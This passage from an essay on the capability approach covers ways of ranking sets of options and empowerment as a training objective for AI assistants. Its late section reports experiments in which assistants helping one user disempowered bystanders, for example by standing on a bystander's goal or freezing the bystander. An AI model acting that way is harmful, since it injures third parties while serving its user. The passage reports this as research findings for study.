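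Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found that dominance, which had looked like the one part of the valuation that everybody could accept, conflicts with respect for people's differing values. Their *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (2008) extended the result to many other kinds of decision.

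Mira and Tom can illustrate the proof. Let Mira's weight on outings be 0.5, so that she values (2,3) above (3,1), and let Tom's be 0.8, so that he values (3,1) above (2,3). We respect their values by judging each person's lives as that person would. Now take a little away from the combination each of them prefers. Mira still does better with (1.9, 2.9) than with (3,1), by 2.4 to 2, and Tom still does better with (2.9, 0.9) than with (2,3), by 2.5 to 2.2. Four judgements follow:

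1. Mira with (1.9, 2.9) is better off than Mira with (3,1), by her values.
2. Mira with (3,1) is better off than Tom with (2.9, 0.9), because she has more of both.
3. Tom with (2.9, 0.9) is better off than Tom with (2,3), by his values.
4. Tom with (2,3) is better off than Mira with (1.9, 2.9), because he has more of both.

These four judgements form a circle, so an evaluator cannot hold all of them and still have a consistent ranking. The argument assumes that small changes in functionings don't reverse a clear preference. Kaplow and Shavell used the same kind of continuity assumption, and Pattanaik and Xu derive a version of Kaplow and Shavell's theorem from their own. *Liberal resourcism (2013)* finds a similar incoherence in theories that measure people's advantage by their resources.

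One could keep a consistent ranking by giving up continuity, but this usually means giving one consideration absolute priority over the others, which is hard to accept if that consideration is a few minutes of reading. Fleurbaey instead gives up part of dominance. Under equivalent income, Tom could have £1,600 a month and slightly stronger legs than Mira and still count as worse off, if he would accept an income of £1,000 a month in exchange for full mobility. This is less strange than it sounds, since the mobility he lacks matters more to him than to Mira. Dominance still holds between people at the reference level, where more income always means being better off.

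The conflict arises only when we compare lives led by people with different values. It still matters for an assistant that serves one person, because that person's values can change. The argument works just as well if we replace Tom with Mira a year from now. A designer who judges each year of Mira's life by the values she holds that year, and also insists that more outings and more reading always make her better off, will run into the same circle. This is a problem for an assistant that influences what its user values.

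### Dworkin's collapse argument

In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that equality of capability was a distinct view, arguing that it becomes either equality of welfare or equality of resources. A government that makes people equally capable of complex achievements such as happiness and self-respect is in effect equalising welfare. A government that only ensures that differences in achievement come from people's choices and personalities, and not from what they have to work with, is equalising resources. Dworkin counted health, strength and talent as personal resources, so on his view weak legs are a lack of resources, just as poverty is.

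Sen treats happiness as only one functioning among many, so the part about welfare doesn't fit his view. It would apply if functionings were weighted by how much each contributes to life satisfaction, as Schokkaert proposed in 2007. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this would raise the question of whether functionings were merely a means to happiness.

The part about resources is more serious, because a resource theory that includes health already covers much of what conversion factors were supposed to add. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen answered that even if the two approaches were equivalent in practice, resources would matter only because of what people can do with them, so it makes more sense to start from capabilities. The two also seem to differ in some cases. A woman whose neighbours won't tolerate women cycling may have a bicycle, strong legs and plenty of money. Her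 capability set lacks cycling, but she lacks no resource unless we count her neighbours' attitudes as one.

Dworkin's theory needs a valuation too. To decide how much compensation a disabled person should receive, he asked how much insurance people would have bought against the disability if they had all faced the same risk. The weights come from hypothetical preferences. The relocation claim is therefore at least as much of a problem for his resource-based theory as for the capability approach.

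### Formal welfarism with capabilities

Sen's critics often treat the missing weights as an unfinished part of his theory. In a review of *The Idea of Justice*, the political scientist Ian Shapiro asked whether some capabilities matter more than others and whether governments should equalise the number that people can develop. Baujard and Gilardone think critics who ask such questions treat Sen's approach as formal welfarism with capability in place of utility, which would need only weights and a method of combining people's capabilities to be complete.

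Baujard and Gilardone argue that Sen used capability mainly to challenge the reliance on utility. Showing that capability is a better measure than utility does not show that it is the best one. At the end of the 1979 lecture, Sen said that his case against the other measures would stand even if his readers rejected his proposal about basic capabilities. In a later conversation he exclaimed, "I'm not a capability theorist!" According to Baujard and Gilardone, he is really committed to people deciding through public reasoning what counts, and those people might decide on something other than capability.

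Some evidence counts against Baujard and Gilardone's interpretation, and they acknowledge part of it. Sen wrote of a "change of focus" to capability as late as 2009, in a book that discusses capabilities at length. But their interpretation makes sense of his refusal to supply weights for thirty years, which would otherwise be odd. It also means that the relocation claim is not much of an objection to Sen, who never said that capabilities would settle what people should value. The claim still counts against a designer who takes capability from Sen and leaves out the public reasoning, because an AI objective has to contain some valuation before the system can act on it.

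### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose changing how AI systems represent values, in order to align both the systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, with what people value. They think two common ways of representing values fail. Preference orderings mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, don't commit developers to any account of what a value is, so a political slogan can pass for one.

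They also apply a version of the relocation claim to preferences. They argue that repairing preferences takes outside judgements, because the preferences don't determine what counts as full information or which choices, such as those made under addiction, to leave out. Even asking people what they prefer involves such judgements. One has to choose among endlessly many possible comparisons, and to find out whether someone values integrity, one must already know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind is a relevant test.

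Their alternative is a "thick model of value", a structured representation of what a person values, why, and how those values support one another. It should distinguish values from passing tastes, represent shared norms as well as individual aims, and let a system apply a person's values in new situations. They compare it to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anybody should say. In one of their examples, a health assistant works out that its user cares about vitality and joy, and doesn't try to maximise her lifespan.

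For Mira this would be an improvement over a bare ranking, since it would show whether she chose Serve out of fear or because she enjoys a quiet life. It might also show that she values outings only for the company, in which case visitors could be just as good.

It is less clear that a thick model escapes the relocation claim. Edelman and colleagues want the model to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, and to separate them from signals such as fads and addictions. Drawing that line is already a choice about what counts. Suppose Mira genuinely values both her independence and her peace and quiet, and the two favour different assistants. Knowing her reasons for both doesn't determine $w$ unless she has also decided how much each matters to her. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations,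 so there is little evidence yet of how well such a system would handle this kind of conflict.

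## Ranking sets of options by the freedom they give

Serve and Enable tie at a weight of two-thirds if we judge each assistant by the best life it makes available to Mira. This rule gives Enable no credit for offering three combinations where Serve offers one, although Sen thinks that having a choice may matter in itself. Economists have proposed many other rules for ranking sets of options, most of which assume that the person will end up with exactly one option and can have whichever she picks.

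### A set is worth its best member

The usual rule in economics is indirect utility, which gives a set the value of its best option. If $u(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the value of the set $A$ is

$$V(A) = \max_{a \in A} u(a).$$

If we score each of Mira's combinations by adding outings and reading, Serve gets 5, Enable 4 and Gadgets 2.

*Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), gives a condition that identifies the rule. If one set is at least as good as another, adding all the second set's options to the first must leave it exactly as good as before. So if Mira has Serve, and Serve is at least as good as Enable, her options are exactly as good whether or not she also has everything that Enable makes possible.

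Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates the problem using the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By indirect utility, a society that lets her be only an engineer is as good for her as one where she picks engineering from a wide range of attractive careers, because the options she doesn't choose have no value.

The rule also returns us to utility. If $u$ represents Mira's preferences, a set's value is the utility of what she would choose from it. If an evaluator supplies $u$, the evaluator has assumed a theory of value, as we did when we added outings and reading with equal weights. In both cases the capability set only helps to predict which life she will lead, and the evaluator then judges that life.

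Barberà and colleagues list several reasons to give unchosen options some value. One is that people may be unsure what they will want later. John Stuart Mill thought that freedom to choose makes a society more diverse and that choosing develops a person's faculties. Robert Nozick thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to a plan of their own. These reasons don't all support the same rule for ranking sets of options.

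### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set preferences aside and asked how to rank sets purely by the freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions:

- No choice: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Some choice: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they compare.

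They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets by the number of options they contain.

The proof first shows that swapping one option for another doesn't change how much freedom a set offers. By the first condition, {walk} and {train} offer equal freedom, and by independence they still do after we add the bus to each. So {walk, bus} offers as much freedom as {train, bus}. In the same way, {bus} and {taxi} offer equal freedom, and adding the train to each shows that {train, bus} offers as much as {train, taxi}. Therefore {walk, bus} and {train, taxi} offer equal freedom, and similar swaps show the same for any two sets of the same size.

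Next, {walk, bus} offers more freedom than {walk}. If we add the same options to both sets, the first still offers more freedom, by independence. Any extra option therefore adds freedom. Since sets of the same size offer equal freedom, the ranking depends only on the number of options.

For Mira, counting ranks Gadgets first with 4 options, then Enable with 3 and Serve with 1. Ranking the sets by their best member gives the reverse order.

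The relocation claim still applies to counting, even though counting uses neither Mira's preferences nor any weights, because someone has to decide what counts as one option. We described Serve's routine as fixed. Suppose instead that Mira may decline any part of what an assistant offers. With Serve she can then have any level of outings up to 2 and any level of reading up to 3, which gives her 12 combinations. On the same assumption Enable gives her 13 and Gadgets still gives her 4, so Gadgets falls from first place to last. The result also depends on having four levels of each functioning. If outings could be of any length, Mira would have infinitely many options and counting would give no answer. Some measures of an AI agent's options also require deciding which outcomes to treat as distinct.

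Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend the counting rule, and in their abstract they call it a "naive principle". Foster weakened their conditions one at a time to see which is responsible for it. If an extra option only has to leave freedom no lower, counting still satisfies the conditions, but so does a trivial ranking on which all sets are equal. If independence covers adding options but not removing them, the only further possibility is to count up to some limit, say five, and ignore any options beyond that. So the result comes mainly from the first condition, that all sets with one option are equal.

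Sen objected to that same condition. Suppose you want to walk home from the office. In one case your only option is to walk, and in the other your only option is to hop home on one leg. Sen thought it absurd to say that you have as much effective freedom in the second case as in the first.

Foster thinks counting options suits an evaluator who cannot tell them apart, which is an unrealistic degree of ignorance. Anyone who knows that people would rather walk than hop has to explain why they are ignoring that preference. That seems right. Like the welfarism theorem, the counting theorem derives a strong conclusion from a condition that already excludes the information in dispute.

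### Duplicate and bad options

Counting also goes wrong when options are nearly the same. Suppose a town has a train and a red bus, and the council adds a blue bus that runs on the red bus's route at the same times. Counting treats the blue bus as adding as much freedom as a ferry to somewhere new would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, a choice between two equally effective and sustainable brands of washing liquid.

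The independence condition is part of the problem, because how much freedom an option adds can depend on which options are already there. By the first condition, a town with only a red bus offers as much freedom as a town with only a train. If each town then gets a blue bus, independence implies that they still offer equal freedom, even though only people in the second town can choose between bus and train.

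One repair is to sort similar options into groups and count the groups, or to measure how far apart the options are. This works for the buses, but someone has to decide which differences matter. Colour seems irrelevant to transport, but it would matter if Mira, whose sight is fading, could make out only the red bus. Similarly, the Encyclopedia notes that the choice between brands of washing liquid would matter if one of them affected people's health. Groups can also be hard to draw, because small differences add up. A bus at 8.00 is much like one at 8.05, which is much like one at 8.10, but a bus at 8.00 is no substitute for one at midnight.

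Taking diversity into account does not solve the problem of bad options and may make it worse. Hopping home is very different from walking home, so a rule that rewards variety gives it a high score.

Another repair uses a theory of value to weight each option by its quality, then adds up the weights. If the weight is outings plus reading, Enable scores 12, Serve 5 and Gadgets 4. Gadgets no longer gains much from its poor combinations. But a second copy of Serve's routine, perhaps with a different voice reading aloud, would raise Serve's score from 5 to 10, so duplicates still count in full.

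### Options that a reasonable person might choose

In a 1982 paper that Pattanaik and Xu did not know about, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already tried to distinguish options that matter from options that don't. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. They held that adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged.

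These two principles conflict with the condition that all single options offer equal freedom. Assume that every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop:

1. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, because walking is significant.
2. {hop} and {walk} offer equal freedom, because neither contains a choice.
3. Adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing, because nobody reasonable would pick it.

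So {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}, which offers as much as {walk}, which offers as much as {walk, hop}. But then {walk, hop} would have to offer more freedom than itself, which is a contradiction.

Sen's example suggests dropping the second step, and Sugden later questioned the first. Choosing among three careers that each have merits may take a person a lot of thought, but adding a fourth that is obviously better removes the need to think. If freedom matters because choosing develops our faculties, as Mill held, adding the fourth career may reduce her freedom. Both replies are reasonable, because Sen and Sugden have different ideas of why freedom matters.

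Barberà and colleagues also describe rules that count only the options that would be best for some reasonable person. Suppose that reasonable people all want more outings and more reading but weigh them differently. Gadgets then has one option that counts, (1,1), and Serve also has one. Enable has three, though (2,2) is best only for someone who weighs outings and reading equally, and for that person it ties with the other two.

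Serve only draws with Gadgets, which is odd because Gadgets' best combination is much worse. A second version of the rule therefore disregards any option if every reasonable person would prefer something in the other set. Serve now beats Gadgets by 1 to 0. Serve and Enable tie at 1 each, because every reasonable person would prefer Serve's (2,3) to all of Enable's combinations except (3,1). If every reasonable person put less than two-thirds of the weight on outings, (3,1) would drop out too and Serve would win.

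The result depends on who counts as reasonable, which Jones and Sugden took as given. Under their approach, Mira's freedom does not depend on her own preferences, and the approach allows that no reasonable person may share them. This protects her if she has learned to want little, but an option that only she cares about may count for nothing. Foster mentions that other interpretations are possible, and the group could instead be the preferences people in a society actually have. That replaces the theory of reasonableness with other people's preferences, which may also have adapted to hardship.

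### Trading quality against number

Several rules combine the best member with the count. One ranks sets by their best member and uses the number of options only to break ties. Another does the reverse. Mira's three sets don't tie on either measure, so these rules rank them the same way as the two simple ones do.

A more cautious rule ranks one set above another only if the first does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. Foster reports that with five options, none of them equally good, this leaves only about 10% of comparisons undecided. But ranking Mira's sets by quality gives the reverse of ranking them by number, so the rule cannot rank any two of them, not even Serve above Gadgets.

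An evaluator could also add the two measures. If a point of quality is worth $q$ extra options, Serve scores $5q + 1$, Enable $4q + 3$ and Gadgets $2q + 4$. Gadgets ranks first when $q$ is below one half, Enable when $q$ is between one half and 2, and Serve when $q$ is above 2. A designer who prefers Enable can simply pick a $q$ in the middle range, so the formula gives no independent reason for choosing Enable unless something other than that preference fixes $q$.

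### Kreps on future preferences

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gives the most convincing account of why unchosen options matter, and one of the oldest. It describes a person who chooses a set of options now and one option from it later, as someone might book a restaurant today and order tomorrow. She finds a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and she may strictly prefer a set of two options to either option alone.

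Kreps added a condition about when extra options stop helping. If adding some options to a set is worth nothing to her, adding them to a larger set that contains the first must also be worth nothing. He proved that a person whose ranking of sets is complete, transitive and meets these conditions behaves as if she were unsure what she will want. There is a list of possible future preferences $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ such that she ranks sets by

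$$V(A) = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A} u_s(a).$$

For each possible future preference, the formula takes the value of the best option in the set, then adds up these values. We can also weight each term by a probability $p_s$.

Suppose Mira puts a weight of 0.9 on outings on lively days and 0.1 on quiet days. Half her days are lively and half are quiet, and she can choose again every morning.

| Assistant | Best on a lively day | Best on a quiet day | Average |
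|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Enable | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Gadgets | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Enable ranks first because it lets her walk a lot on lively days and read a lot on quiet ones. If she had the average weight of 0.5 every day, Serve would rank above Enable. Enable's advantage comes entirely from letting her suit her activity to the day, and it holds as long as more than one day in eight is lively.

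This handles both duplicates and bad options. A blue bus adds value only if Mira might some day prefer it to the red one, and (0,0) adds nothing to Gadgets. Enable could even drop (2,2) without losing value, because it is not Mira's best option on either kind of day.

The formula also connects the two rules we began with. If only one future preference is possible, it becomes indirect utility. Foster shows that a later version by Kenneth Arrow, which uses probabilities, can become counting if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely. Counting is therefore a reasonable rule when we know nothing about a person's preferences. We know more than that about Mira, who is unlikely to prefer (0,0) to everything else.

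Kreps's theorem starts from a person's ranking of sets and gives numbers that represent it, so the values are only representational utility. If Mira says she prefers Serve to Enable, the theorem can represent her as someone who expects few lively days, but it gives a designer no reason to think she is mistaken. A designer who disagrees has to replace her forecast with his own, which again requires preferences or a theory of her good.

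Her ranking doesn't show how likely she thinks each kind of day is, either, because doubling a probability and halving the utilities that go with it leaves the result of the formula unchanged. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) removed part of the ambiguity by enlarging the range of sets a person ranks, which makes the set of possible future preferences essentially unique.

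Ranking the options is harder when an assistant affects its user's preferences. After a year of Serve, Mira might have a lively day only once a fortnight. Serve would then score higher than Enable, partly because it had made her lively days rarer. The designer has to decide whether to use the preferences she would have with Serve, with Enable or with neither, and Kreps's formula doesn't determine which.

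On Kreps's account, choice also has no value when a person is sure what she will want, so the sceptic about Sen's four ways of living can accept everything Kreps says. Flexibility explains much, perhaps most, of why people want options, but it doesn't cover Mill's or Nozick's reasons.

### Options that other people forbid

None of these rules depends on why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues compare a man who cannot become a footballer because of a physical handicap with one the state excludes because he is black. The same careers may be open to both, but many people would say the second has lost more freedom.

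The philosopher Martin van Hees proposed separating the options that are technically feasible for a person from those that other people also permit. We can apply this to Ann, who cannot take evening classes because of water damage in Flood and because the town excludes her in Ban. Suppose that in both cases she can still visit friends or stay at home. She then has two permitted options in each case, but Ban leaves her a third feasible option, since the classes are still technically possible for her.

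One of van Hees's rules counts permitted options, and it ranks Flood and Ban equally. Another counts the feasible options that somebody forbids, and Ann has none of these in Flood and one in Ban. A third takes the share of feasible options that are permitted, which is 100% in Flood and 67% in Ban. The last two rules therefore rank Flood above Ban, as Sen's critique of welfarism would lead us to expect. But to apply them, we have to decide which obstacles count as other people's doing.

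### Whether more options can harm

Under most of the rules so far, an extra option never makes a set worse. Foster notes that this assumes the new options have some positive value, the burden of deciding among more options does not outweigh the benefit, and the person controls the choice. If chance picked the option, a poor addition would lower her expected result, and if an enemy picked it, every addition would be a risk.

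These assumptions look less safe in Mira's case. If she often pressed the wrong button, she would in effect pick at random from Gadgets, and her average score for outings plus reading would be 1, although her best option scores 2. She might also find choosing between walking and reading every morning tiring. Gadgets could then be worse for her than its best option alone, and some of Enable's advantage would disappear.

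People sometimes want fewer options even when they are in control. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake because she expects to be tempted. Kreps's conditions rule this out because they require a set to be at least as good as any of its subsets. Dekel and colleagues drop that requirement, so a person may prefer to limit her later choices. In their model, adding an option can lower a set's value if it would satisfy certain of her possible future preferences.

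A defender of larger sets can reply that these cases misdescribe the options. If Mira can't reliably work a device, the outing it would allow isn't really open to her, so that outing doesn't belong in her capability set. The dieter's two restaurants offer different things, because eating a salad while resisting cake is not the same as eating one without temptation. Sen's refined functionings similarly treat the available alternatives as part of what a person does.

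The reply works well for the devices, since Sen always meant real opportunities, but less well for the dieter. If we describe each option finely enough to include the temptation, the larger set no longer contains the smaller one, and the principle that more options are never worse applies to hardly anything. It seems better to admit that extra options can harm people and ask how easy those options are to ignore. Mira can ignore a blue bus quite easily, but she might find it much harder to ignore an assistant that asks her every morning to choose between walking and reading.

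## Empowerment as a training objective for AI assistants

Every rule for ranking Mira's sets needed someone to list her options first. Machine learning researchers have a measure called empowerment, which a computer can calculate from a model of how a person's actions change the world. Since about 2016, some of them have proposed that an AI assistant should try to increase the empowerment of the person it serves.

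### Influence measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They defined it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and a later state $S$,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

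where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the state before we know the action and $H(S \mid A)$ is what remains once we know it. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so empowerment uses the probabilities $p(a)$ that make it largest:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Suppose a device has four buttons, each certain to lead to a different state. If Mira presses them equally often, someone who doesn't know which one she pressed has 2 bits of uncertainty about the resulting state. Learning which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons lead to the same state, she can reach only three states, and her empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

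Unreliable actions add less empowerment. Two reliable buttons with different effects give a person 1 bit of empowerment, but if each does the other's job one time in ten, they give 0.53 bits. If each does the other's job half the time, they give none, because it makes no difference which one the person presses.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains why empowerment is defined as a maximum. If 99 of 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect, an agent that picks among them at random will almost always get the common result, and the mutual information between its actions and their effects will be about 0.08 bits. Taking the unusual action half the time would give the maximum, 1 bit, which is the agent's empowerment. Empowerment therefore depends on what an agent could do, whatever it usually does, and in this respect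 it resembles a capability set.

The measure can also cover several steps. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe an agent in a maze. At each step, it can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. On open ground, it can reach 61 squares in five steps, an empowerment of 5.9 bits. At the end of a long corridor, it can reach only six, or 2.6 bits.

If we treat each of Mira's combinations as a state she can reach with certainty, her empowerment is 0 bits under Serve, 1.58 under Enable and 2 under Gadgets. Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule ranks the three in the same order, since taking logarithms doesn't change an order. An assistant that maximised her empowerment, measured this way, would give her Gadgets.

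### From animals to assistants

Empowerment began as an idea about how organisms behave when they have no particular task. Evolution gives too little feedback to prepare an animal for every situation, so a general preference for being in control might serve it well. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better with more empowerment.

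*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces how researchers extended the measure from an agent's own empowerment to other people's. In 2016 Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues designed a companion for computer games that took account of the player's empowerment as well as its own. The next year Salge and Polani proposed three principles based on empowerment to replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules in his fiction that forbid robots to harm or disobey people. A robot can't follow such laws without understanding words like "harm". One of Salge and Polani's principles requires the robot to keep the human's empowerment high.

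Reinforcement learning researchers then trained assistants on versions of this principle. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues added an estimate of the human's empowerment to an assistant's reward, based on the variety of states the human could end up in. In 2022 Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained agents to keep another agent's choices open, also based on the states that agent could reach. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a method that scales to larger problems. All three groups tested their assistants mainly in simple grids or settings like video games.

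Empowerment is an attractive objective for assistants because the system does not have to infer what the person wants. An assistant that infers a goal may guess wrong and help with the wrong thing, whereas one that raises empowerment can clear a blocked corridor without knowing which room the person is heading for. The objective also does not depend on approval from users, who may rate disempowering conversations highly, so an assistant would gain nothing by persuading a user to expect less.

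The scalable version gives up part of this advantage. Finding the maximum is very hard when a person has many possible actions, so Myers and colleagues instead measured how much information the person's actions carry given how she actually behaves. They call this effective empowerment. If Mira takes the same walk every day, her choice of walk carries no information, so it adds nothing to her effective empowerment even if ten other walks are open to her. Effective empowerment therefore leaves out the options she never takes, which a capability set includes.

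### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that rests on a wrong guess, and the programmer accepts it and then has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where there is a decision to make. They trained it as follows:

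1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model read the code before the cut, but not the problem the program is meant to solve, and estimate how likely each following token is. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, token by token, and keep the longest stretch of code for which the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch when it sees the code before the cut.

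Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. Their running product falls from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Predictability matters for empowerment because a token cannot carry more information about the rest of the program than there was uncertainty about the token itself. If anyone could have predicted what the programmer would type next, she gives up almost no influence by letting the assistant type it. The converse does not hold, since a token that is hard to predict may be trivial, such as a variable name. A predictable choice can also be important for a particular person. If most programmers store customers' data in a certain way, the assistant will probably do so too, even for a programmer who would have chosen differently if she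 had stopped to think. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of the uncertainty rough.

Their training data came from 4,138 competitive programming questions, each with a solution written by Gemma-3-27B, a language model standing in for the human. They trained three small models as assistants and tested them on 554 new problems. A larger model acted as the programmer, and could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. They compared these assistants with the same models without the training, with or without a cap on suggestion length, and with models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved.

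| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained for empowerment | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The empowerment assistants did best in all six pairings, though the standard errors are about two percentage points, so the fifth row is close to a tie. The abstract claims an average improvement of 192% over one type of trained alternative, but only the most favourable pairing in the tables comes close to that. The results show that stopping at unpredictable points works better than stopping after a set number of tokens, but Ellis and colleagues report no score for the simulated programmer working alone, so it is unclear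 how much any of the assistants helped.

They then ran a study in which 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. Participants spent 25 minutes on the problem without help and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was Llama-3.1-8B trained for empowerment, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

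Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more than the other assistant. If people had no preference, 14 or more would choose it about 1.5% of the time. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the other assistant's 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 compared with 12.9).

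These results suggest that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less, but they are weak evidence about empowerment. Participants worked on the same problem three times, and Ellis and colleagues don't report how much of it they solved with each assistant. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations, so the assistant could learn to write a stretch with only about a 6% chance of being exactly what the programmer would type. The main result is a preference, the kind of evidence that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. The study also didn't measure what participants could do without the assistant afterwards. The method trains the assistant to take over whatever a person does predictably, and for Mira that might be making breakfast. If she gradually lost the ability to make it, the training signal wouldn't record the loss.

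### Other people in the same space

The programmers in the study worked alone, but most people share resources with others. Suppose Mira's town has one accessible minibus, and her assistant books it every morning to keep her options open. This raises her empowerment all day, even if she stays at home, while Tom, who also needs it, can't go anywhere.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how often helping one person disempowers another. The experiment used 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help the user. The user and the bystander took the shortest path to their own goals, and each goal reappeared elsewhere once reached. The paper measured effective empowerment three moves ahead and counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less of it over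 the episode than it would have had alongside an assistant acting at random.

One study compared an assistant that raised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows how often a bystander was worse off. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Raises empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
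| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, an assistant that could push but not pull boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In others, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

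Helping one person can harm another, but empowerment does better than inferring goals in this comparison. The two objectives differ a great deal for the more capable assistants, but not significantly for those that have to stand next to a box to move it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the 96% arises because an assistant with a particular goal in mind may treat the bystander's movements as interference and stop them. An assistant that raises empowerment calculates the user's future options on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it has less to gain from freezing anyone.

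The bystanders were simple programs that never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. An assistant acting at random will also sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so some of the measured losses are just the absence of that help. The exact percentages probably wouldn't carry over to a household or an office, but the mechanism seems likely to apply wherever people compete for the same space or the same minibus.

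The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues tried in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached its goals significantly less often. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and acknowledge that the measure doesn't determine whom to prioritise, so someone has to choose the weights, as they did when comparing outings with reading.

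### Outcomes that nobody wants

Empowerment counts all distinguishable outcomes equally, whatever they are worth. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person play with a board of seven switches. At each move the person can flip any switch or do nothing, which makes eight choices, so three moves allow $8^3 = 512$ histories, or 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and opens the way to every goal. The person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or never reach one, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches. Claude, an AI model, did most of the paper's derivations under one author's direction, but this example is easy to check by hand.

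Salge and colleagues had already warned that a system maximising empowerment will not seek out a state that somebody wants if the state offers little influence. The problem is smaller where most outcomes matter to somebody. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal. Ranking the situations by empowerment gave fairly similar results to ranking them by how reliably the person could reach goals, with an average correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings). But they made the simulation favourable to agreement by including nothing as useless as the switches.

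A defender can reply that designers choose what the measure is sensitive to. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state an agent cares about controlling. If the sensor for Mira records only outings and reading, useless switches add nothing. But whoever chooses the sensor also chooses which functionings count and how finely to measure them. The sensor also doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones among the things it records. Gadgets still gets 2 bits and Enable 1.58, because staying at home with nothing to read counts as a distinct state like any other.

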